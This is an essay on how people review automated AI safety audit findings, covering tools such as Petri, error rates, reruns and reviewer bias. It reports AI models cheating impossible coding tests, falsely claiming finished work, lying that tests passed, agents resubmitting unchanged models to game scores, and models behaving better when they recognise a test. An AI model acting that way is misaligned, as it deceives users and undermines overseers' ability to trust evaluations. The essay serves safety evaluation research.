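Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says its open-source tool Petri automates much of the work of testing a model for harmful behavior. A researcher describes what to look for, and an AI agent holds conversations with the model in simulated situations. Other AI models then score the conversations and pick out the most worrying ones for people to read. Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 sets of instructions.

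People who read only the conversations that a tool scores as most worrying can find out how many are false alarms, but not how often the tool gives a worrying conversation a low score, because they never read the low-scoring ones.

Researchers can measure such misses by planting something for the tool to find. When Anthropic tested its audit on three models built to commit sabotage, its automated agent exposed only one without help. A person caught the other two by reading some of the highest-scoring conversations. Three models are too few for a reliable miss rate, but the test shows that a reassuring report from the agent alone could be wrong.

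Another possible fault is that the tests look artificial. A model that recognizes a test might behave better than usual, or take the task less seriously and cheat more. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) examined this in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* by giving Petri instructions, tools and code from real use. Their measure of how well the conversations passed for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the models' rate of cheating did not change significantly. This makes artificiality a less likely explanation for the cheating, although the conversations could still often be distinguished from real ones.

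The way people choose and review cases when checking an automated tool can make it look more accurate than it is. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), one author checked automatic labels on 90 records of AI agents at work. The author and the labels agreed on whether the agent's final answer was correct in all 67 cases where the two could be compared. But the author could see the labels while reviewing, and in those 67 cases had approved all of a record's labels in one step. Agreement was much lower on whether an agent had really verified its work. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, it was 0.28 in one comparison and −0.18 in another. Agreement between human annotators was also low, at 0.29.

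Some researchers outside AI safety have measured misses and false alarms together. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 45 copies of scientific papers with planted errors, to see what they missed, and 15 clean copies, to see how often they objected to something that wasn't wrong. However, the objections were judged by panels of AI models, which may share some of the reviewers' blind spots.

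An error rate also depends on the answers that researchers treat as correct. *Fyan* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether a mathematical statement still means the same thing after someone has translated it into a formal language. The researchers tested it on 300 translations that other people had labeled as faithful or unfaithful, and then checked the labels themselves:

| | Original labels | Checked labels |
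|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful translations the tool missed | 19 | 46 |
| Faithful translations the tool rejected | 39 | 10 |

Most of the apparent false alarms were real errors that the original labels had missed. But the tool had also missed more errors than it first appeared to. If the researchers had rechecked only the 39 cases where the tool seemed too strict, they would have lowered its count of false alarms but left its count of misses at 19, which was too low.

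The same problem arises when human experts supply the correct answers. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), researchers used AI models to look for faults in benchmarks and compared the results with changes that experts had made. In one task, the official solution silently dropped two samples from the data. All five models flagged this, but the experts had not, so the finding counted as a mismatch. The researchers therefore describe their score as a rate of agreement with humans, "not true precision".

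### When a low score is reassuring

In a test of a dangerous ability, such as carrying out cyberattacks, a low score is good news, so evaluators need to look for faults that could have hidden the ability. Even small differences in the setup can hide much of what a model can do. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software that models use to work on SWE-bench Verified, the testing environment, and the limits on how much text models could process, and scores improved significantly.

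The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives other examples from an analysis by Epoch. Changing the software that controls the agent shifted GPT-5's score on the same benchmark by up to 11 percentage points. On a test of science questions, the model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through some companies that offer access to it and below 40% through others. There were also bugs that let agents cheat or stopped them from finishing a task.

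Evaluators can take precautions before they see any score. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one. The name suggests that it lacked some of the usual safeguards, which would keep evaluators from mistaking refusals for a lack of ability. OpenAI supplied this version from the start, so its use didn't depend on whether the first score looked too low.

OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks also found that models were more capable than their scores suggested. The company uses such benchmarks in safety decisions. A faulty test that rejects good code makes a model look less dangerous but also less useful to customers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for faults behind low scores. The audits don't show whether a developer would look as hard for faults behind a low score on a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, where a higher score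 would create problems for the developer and have no commercial benefit.

### Why the published cases are a selected sample

These cases can't show how often evaluators check surprising results, because people mostly publish a check when they find a fault. An evaluator who investigates a strange score and finds no fault has little to report. If a developer finds a broken grader before releasing a model, it can fix the grader and never mention it.

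Developers may also have a say in what outside evaluators publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said it hadn't changed any conclusions as a result, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

Faults that produce expected results are the least likely to be found. METR estimated the time horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and considered this in line with the trend. If a fault in the evaluation had halved the estimate, the true figure would have been 324 minutes, still within that range, and the result would not have looked wrong.

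## What the laboratory findings predict about reviewers of automated safety findings

AI systems now test the safety of other AI systems, and a person has to decide what to do with the results. An automated safety finding is a result about a model's safety that an AI system produced with little human work. A reviewer is the person who accepts it, asks for more checks or dismisses it. If reviewers behave like the scientists in the 2004 study, they may dismiss bad news too quickly. Call a finding adverse if the model misbehaved and reassuring if it didn't. The argument then goes like this:

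1. Reviewers expect the model to pass.
2. A finding that it misbehaves is therefore unexpected.
3. Reviewers know that automated findings contain errors, so they always have a method explanation at hand.
4. People in this position blame the method first.
5. Laboratory scientists often repeat the experiment and change their minds when the result comes back, but reviewers facing a release deadline may not repeat anything.

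If all these premises are true, reviewers doubt adverse findings more than reassuring ones and drop some correct adverse findings. No study seems to have directly compared how reviewers treat the two kinds of finding, so the case for this prediction depends on the premises, some of which are much stronger than others.

### What reviewers expect

Whether premise 1 holds depends on who the reviewer is. A product manager who has watched several models pass the same audit probably expects the next one to pass. A safety researcher may well expect trouble, with reason. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute paper, cites developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

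Someone who knows these figures won't be surprised when another model lies about its work. A clean result would surprise her more, and the laboratory findings predict that she would doubt it. METR reacted roughly this way when it said it might worry more about a future model that seemed much better behaved.

A reviewer can also expect a model to misbehave but hope it passes because she wants it to ship. She might then doubt adverse findings, as the argument predicts, but the laboratory studies couldn't support that prediction because they didn't record what scientists wanted.

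Premise 1 supports premise 2 less than it seems to, because a reviewer who expects a model to pass overall can still expect some bad conversations, particularly if she uses Petri, which shows people the most worrying ones. A model that deceives users in one conversation out of 200 will do so about five times in 1,000. The reviewer can accept all five cases as real and still think the model is safe enough to release. Only a finding serious enough to hold up the release would surprise her.

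A reviewer can also dismiss a finding without blaming the method, by saying that the model was only playing a role or that no real user would ever ask for such a thing. In both cases she accepts that the result is real, so Fugelsang and colleagues would presumably have counted these as theory explanations. Laboratory scientists who gave a theory explanation had usually accepted the surprise, but a safety reviewer can use one to dismiss it. A count of method explanations would therefore miss some dismissals.

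### How much of the doubt is correct

Premise 3 has the most evidence. Much of it comes from software maintainers, who have been receiving large numbers of AI-written vulnerability reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay between $500 and $10,000 for reports of security flaws, according to LWN, a Linux news site. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Copilot or Culprit?* that the share of submissions confirmed as vulnerabilities fell below 5% before curl stopped paying.

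In January 2026, the curl project received seven reports within sixteen hours. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, as saying that some described real bugs but none described a vulnerability. The project stopped paying bug bounties at the end of that month. But Stenberg also knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

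When fewer than one report in 20 is correct, a maintainer is right to doubt each new one. The same could be true of safety reviewers, which is a serious objection to treating their doubt as a bias. Suppose an automated auditor examines 1,000 models, 100 of them deceptive. It flags 80 of the deceptive models and 180 of the 900 honest ones. Only 31% of its 260 flags are correct, while 97% of the 740 models it clears are honest. A reviewer would be right to trust this tool's reassuring findings much more than its adverse ones.

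Reviewers should still check the flags. In the 2004 study, scientists never followed up 31% of their unexpected results. Suppose a tool correctly flags 80 of 100 deceptive models, and reviewers close 30% of its flags without checking them, at the same rate for correct and incorrect flags. The reviewers would dismiss 24 deceptive models, more than the 20 the tool missed, and the number that get through would rise from 20 to 44.

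Justified doubt can also become outdated quickly. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April junk reports were no longer a problem. Almost every security report now involved AI, and maintainers were confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, a rate at least as high as in 2024. Developers from more than two dozen other projects reported the same trend in his informal poll. Better AI tools probably explain part of this, and ending the payments may have discouraged careless reporters.

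Curl's maintainers could notice the improvement because they kept examining reports. Reviewers who start closing automated findings without testing them will keep their old beliefs about the tool's error rate.

Some apparent errors also turn out to be correct, as happened when researchers rechecked the labels for Fyan. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes tests of an AI auditor on research materials, some of them meant to be free of faults. Several of the auditor's flags on those materials were right. In one case, a report described a run that no file had performed, and in another, a unit label contradicted the code's documentation.

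Reassuring findings contain errors too, and reviewers may be worse at catching them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers train AI systems to produce research that people approve of, the remaining errors will be the ones people don't notice. They also expect AI systems to make mistakes unlike human ones. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested. If the model noticed, it might behave well, and the reviewer would see only a good score. Although this is an argument rather than a measurement, it gives reviewers a reason to check some of the findings they like.

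### How people have treated findings by AI

Premise 4 is that people will blame the method, but the largest body of evidence on people who handle AI-generated findings shows that they mostly don't respond. Liu and colleagues examined 120,918 bug reports that 101 open-source projects received between January 2024 and September 2026. They used AI models to classify the reports, and people settled the cases where two models disagreed. An AI system had discovered the bug in 396 of the reports.

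Fewer than 20% of the AI-discovered reports received a reply from a maintainer within 30 days. On average, maintainers took 0.93 fewer actions, such as trying to reproduce the bug or looking into the code, on these reports than on others from the same project and quarter. Of the 160 closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict, and 71 of those had no comment at all, so a reader can't tell why they were closed. Some maintainers may have fixed the bug without saying so, and some reporters may have closed their own reports.

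Distrust of AI alone doesn't explain this, because maintainers took 0.46 more actions than usual when a person had run into a bug and used AI to help investigate or describe it. Liu and colleagues think AI-discovered bugs attract less interest because they are often found by reading the code, so no user has complained and there may be nobody to answer questions. Safety reviewers could react in the same way to deception in a simulated conversation. They would presumably take it more seriously if a customer had been deceived, but testing is meant to find the problem before that happens.

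Maintainers who did examine AI-written material often found problems with it. They rejected eight of 34 AI-written reproducers (code or instructions for triggering the bug), or 23.5%, compared with 5.1% of other reproducers. They also rejected about a third of the technical claims in reports that they had confirmed as valid. A bug can be real even if the report explains it incorrectly. Similarly, if an auditor says that a model lied to avoid being shut down, a reviewer may have good reason to reject the claimed motive without rejecting the claim that the model lied.

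Liu and colleagues also submitted 53 reports of their own about bugs that AI had discovered. They first reran each reproducer on the latest version of the software and named a person who would answer questions. Maintainers confirmed 37 of the bugs, rejected two and had not decided on the rest. These reports weren't typical. The team had found the bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program unusual inputs until it fails, and a crash is much harder to dispute than a claim about what the code might do.

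People who agree to examine AI-generated findings in a study seem more willing to accept them. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), five specialists judged 24 faults that an automated tool had reported. A majority confirmed 15 and rejected seven, and the vote was tied on the other two. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating human and AI criticisms of published papers. All three AI reviewers scored higher than the lowest-rated human reviewer on correctness, significance and evidence. But participants in both studies had time set aside for the work, and no release depended on their answers.

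Reviewers can also reject AI-generated research for good reasons. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two researchers reviewed two papers that AI agents had written on questions from the researchers' own work, and rejected both. One reviewer complained that the agent had tried a few signals inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. This is a specific fault that others can check, unlike a general suspicion that AI makes mistakes.

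None of these studies can show whether people doubt adverse findings more than reassuring ones, because every bug report and criticism is bad news for somebody, and nobody files a report when an AI system finds no bugs. Koehler's study of telepathy research suggests how to make the comparison, because he changed an experiment's result while keeping its method the same. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), machine-learning researchers had an hour to find errors in an agent-written paper, some with help from an AI auditor. A study of safety reviewers could combine the two designs. Every reviewer would get the same audit with the same planted flaw, but half would read that the model had deceived users and half that it hadn't. If the first group found the flaw more often, that would be good evidence that reviewers doubt adverse findings more.

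### What reviewers stand to gain

When the biologists in Dunbar's laboratories got an unexpected result, they blamed the method 88% of the time, even though the result might have led to a discovery that made their names. A reviewer who confirms that a model is deceptive may get only a delayed release and annoyed colleagues. If reviewers have less to gain, they might be even more ready to blame the method.

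However, many of the scientists' experiments were meant to develop new methods, which gave them a reason that reviewers may lack. Some reviewers also gain from bad news. An outside evaluator can build a reputation by finding what a developer missed, and a safety team that never finds anything may have trouble justifying its budget. Curl's payments show how strongly such rewards can affect the people who *report* faults. LWN quotes Stenberg as saying that the money was "why every report is labeled critical". Whether a reviewer tends to accept or dismiss a finding may therefore depend on who employs her and what they reward.

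### Researchers who distrusted good news

One project at Anthropic doesn't fit the prediction. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do safety research and designed most of their checks to catch results that looked better than they were.

For each of ten faults, such as deception, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small AI model. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received its score on several safety benchmarks, and repeated this for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total. Because they were looking for fixes, their findings were mostly reassuring claims that a certain method makes a model safer.

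The team said that people couldn't inspect so many methods by rerunning them, and it left most of the checking to software and other AI models. Before adopting a benchmark, the team read about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's responses. Each agent had to describe its method before training began, and the system froze the description so that nobody could change it to fit the score.

The AI monitors looked for agents that had trained a model on benchmark questions or copied answers from a stronger model. Other checks tested whether models had lost general ability. In a larger experiment, the researchers also rejected any method that made the model refuse harmless requests more often. They had set this rule in advance because refusing more requests is the easiest way for a model to look safe. The rule eliminated the method with the best safety score, 48.0, and the winning method scored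 21.6.

These checks were also one-sided, since nobody seems to have looked as hard for sound methods that had scored badly because of a bug. In this project, rejecting a sound method would mean losing a good idea, but wrongly accepting a method could leave people with a model that only looks safe, so there was a reason to look harder for the second mistake.

Even so, one piece of bad news got through the checks rather easily. After training with the best methods, the models followed instructions less well in all ten cases, and in five of them the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points out of 100. The ability check rejected a method only if the fall was too large to be chance, which meant a fall of roughly 11 to 13 points, so all ten passed. Each fall could have been noise. But if training had no effect on this ability, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times. (The cases shared test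 questions, and some shared a model, so the true figure is less extreme.)

Chen and colleagues discuss these falls in an appendix and say in their main text that the methods "largely" preserved ability. Anthropic's public summary says the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities". The researchers may have become more cautious, since they originally titled the report *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and later dropped "Reliably".

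### What a rerun can correct

Rerunning an automated test can take minutes or hours, not Ellen's six weeks, so a reviewer might have plenty of time to repeat a test before a deadline that would stop a biologist from repeating an experiment. This weakens Premise 5, that reviewers may never repeat a test because the release date arrives first.

The bigger problem is that she may learn very little from a rerun. If the same auditor repeats the same scenario and the same judge scores it, any fault in them will probably recur, like the immunologist's dead antibody. The reviewer could use a different AI model as the judge, but AI models tend to share blind spots. In the study with 45 scientists, the criticisms by different AI reviewers overlapped far more than those by different people. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes agents that reviewed 72 student projects. They reliably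 caught technical, code and data problems but missed problems of interpretation and context, which a second agent might well miss too.

Shared faults can also make reassuring findings look stronger than they are. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each suggesting that a new model isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, a reviewer who treats them as independent will be far too confident.

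A real finding may not reappear when a reviewer tests for it again, because AI models don't behave the same way every time. Suppose a model lies in 5% of runs of a particular scenario. If the reviewer reruns it ten times, there is a 60% chance that she will see no lies (0.95¹⁰). She would need 59 runs to bring the chance of missing the behavior below 5%. Three or four reruns without a lie are therefore poor grounds for calling the original finding an error.

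Lucky scores are also easy to get on purpose. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a better score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A reviewer who reruns a deception test until the model passes is doing the same thing, even if she thinks she is checking the result.

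The laboratory studies provide no evidence about release deadlines, so that part of premise 5 is an assumption. Pressure can also come from the number of findings. According to Willison (2026), Stenberg said in May 2026 that curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that he was working more than ever. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same problem in safety research, where AI could produce work faster than people can read it. Hurried reviewers might drop adverse findings without testing them and accept reassuring ones without reading them closely, and both mistakes would make a model look safer than it is.

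Biologists who wrongly dismiss a discovery may get another chance when someone else makes the same discovery. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety researchers can't count on this, because a developer might release a dangerous model before anyone notices the mistake. They are mainly concerned with systems much more capable than today's. A developer can usually fix or withdraw a current model after users complain, but by then the model has already deceived someone.

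### A report of deception before a release

Suppose that ten days before a release, an automated auditor reports that the model lied. In a simulated office, a user asked the model to run security tests on some code. The model replied that the code had passed every test, but the tests had never run. A reviewer reads the conversation and notices that the simulated testing tool returned a blank message. She suspects that the model took it to mean success, which is quite a good method explanation.

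If she treats it as a guess to test, she first writes down her prediction that the model will stop claiming the code passed when the tool returns a clear error message instead of a blank one. She then runs the scenario 60 times with each message and reads the replies herself instead of relying on the original judge.

If the model claims success only after blank messages, the broken tool explains the finding, though she may still worry about a model that reports results it hasn't seen. If it also claims success after error messages, the tool wasn't the cause, and she should treat the deception as real unless she finds another fault. If it never claims success in the 120 runs, she hasn't confirmed her guess, because the original lie may have been rare. A model that lies 1% of the time would have a 30% chance of producing 120 clean runs, so she should record the case as unresolved.

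She also searches for blank messages in conversations that the auditor scored as harmless. The same broken tool might have spoiled some of those tests, perhaps by ending a conversation before the model could lie. If she checked only the adverse finding, she would miss any errors that made the model look safer.

If she instead treats the blank message as a reason to close the case, she writes "tool artifact" and the release goes ahead. She may be right, but neither she nor anyone else has found out. The two approaches leave different records:

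| | Guess tested | Case closed |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fault | The tool returned a blank message | "Tool artifact" |
| Prediction | The model stops claiming success when the tool reports an error | None |
| New evidence | 120 conversations, with a count of false claims under each condition | None |
| Same fault in harmless-looking conversations | The number searched and the number affected | Not examined |
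| Outcome | Fault confirmed, deception confirmed or unresolved | False alarm |

If the reviewer means to test her guess but the release date arrives first, the file will contain a suspected fault and perhaps a prediction, but no later runs. If someone then marks the case as a "false alarm", it will look the same as one she closed on the first day.

Maintainers or contributors deleted seven proposed code changes during data collection for *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), before the researchers could classify them.

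A wrong label can also affect later reviews. If the developer counts the closed case as a false alarm, the auditor's measured error rate goes up, although nobody has shown that the auditor was wrong. The next reviewer will see the higher rate and have a better excuse to close the next report of deception. The developer could prevent this by recording such cases as "unchecked" and leaving them out of the error rate until someone has run the test.
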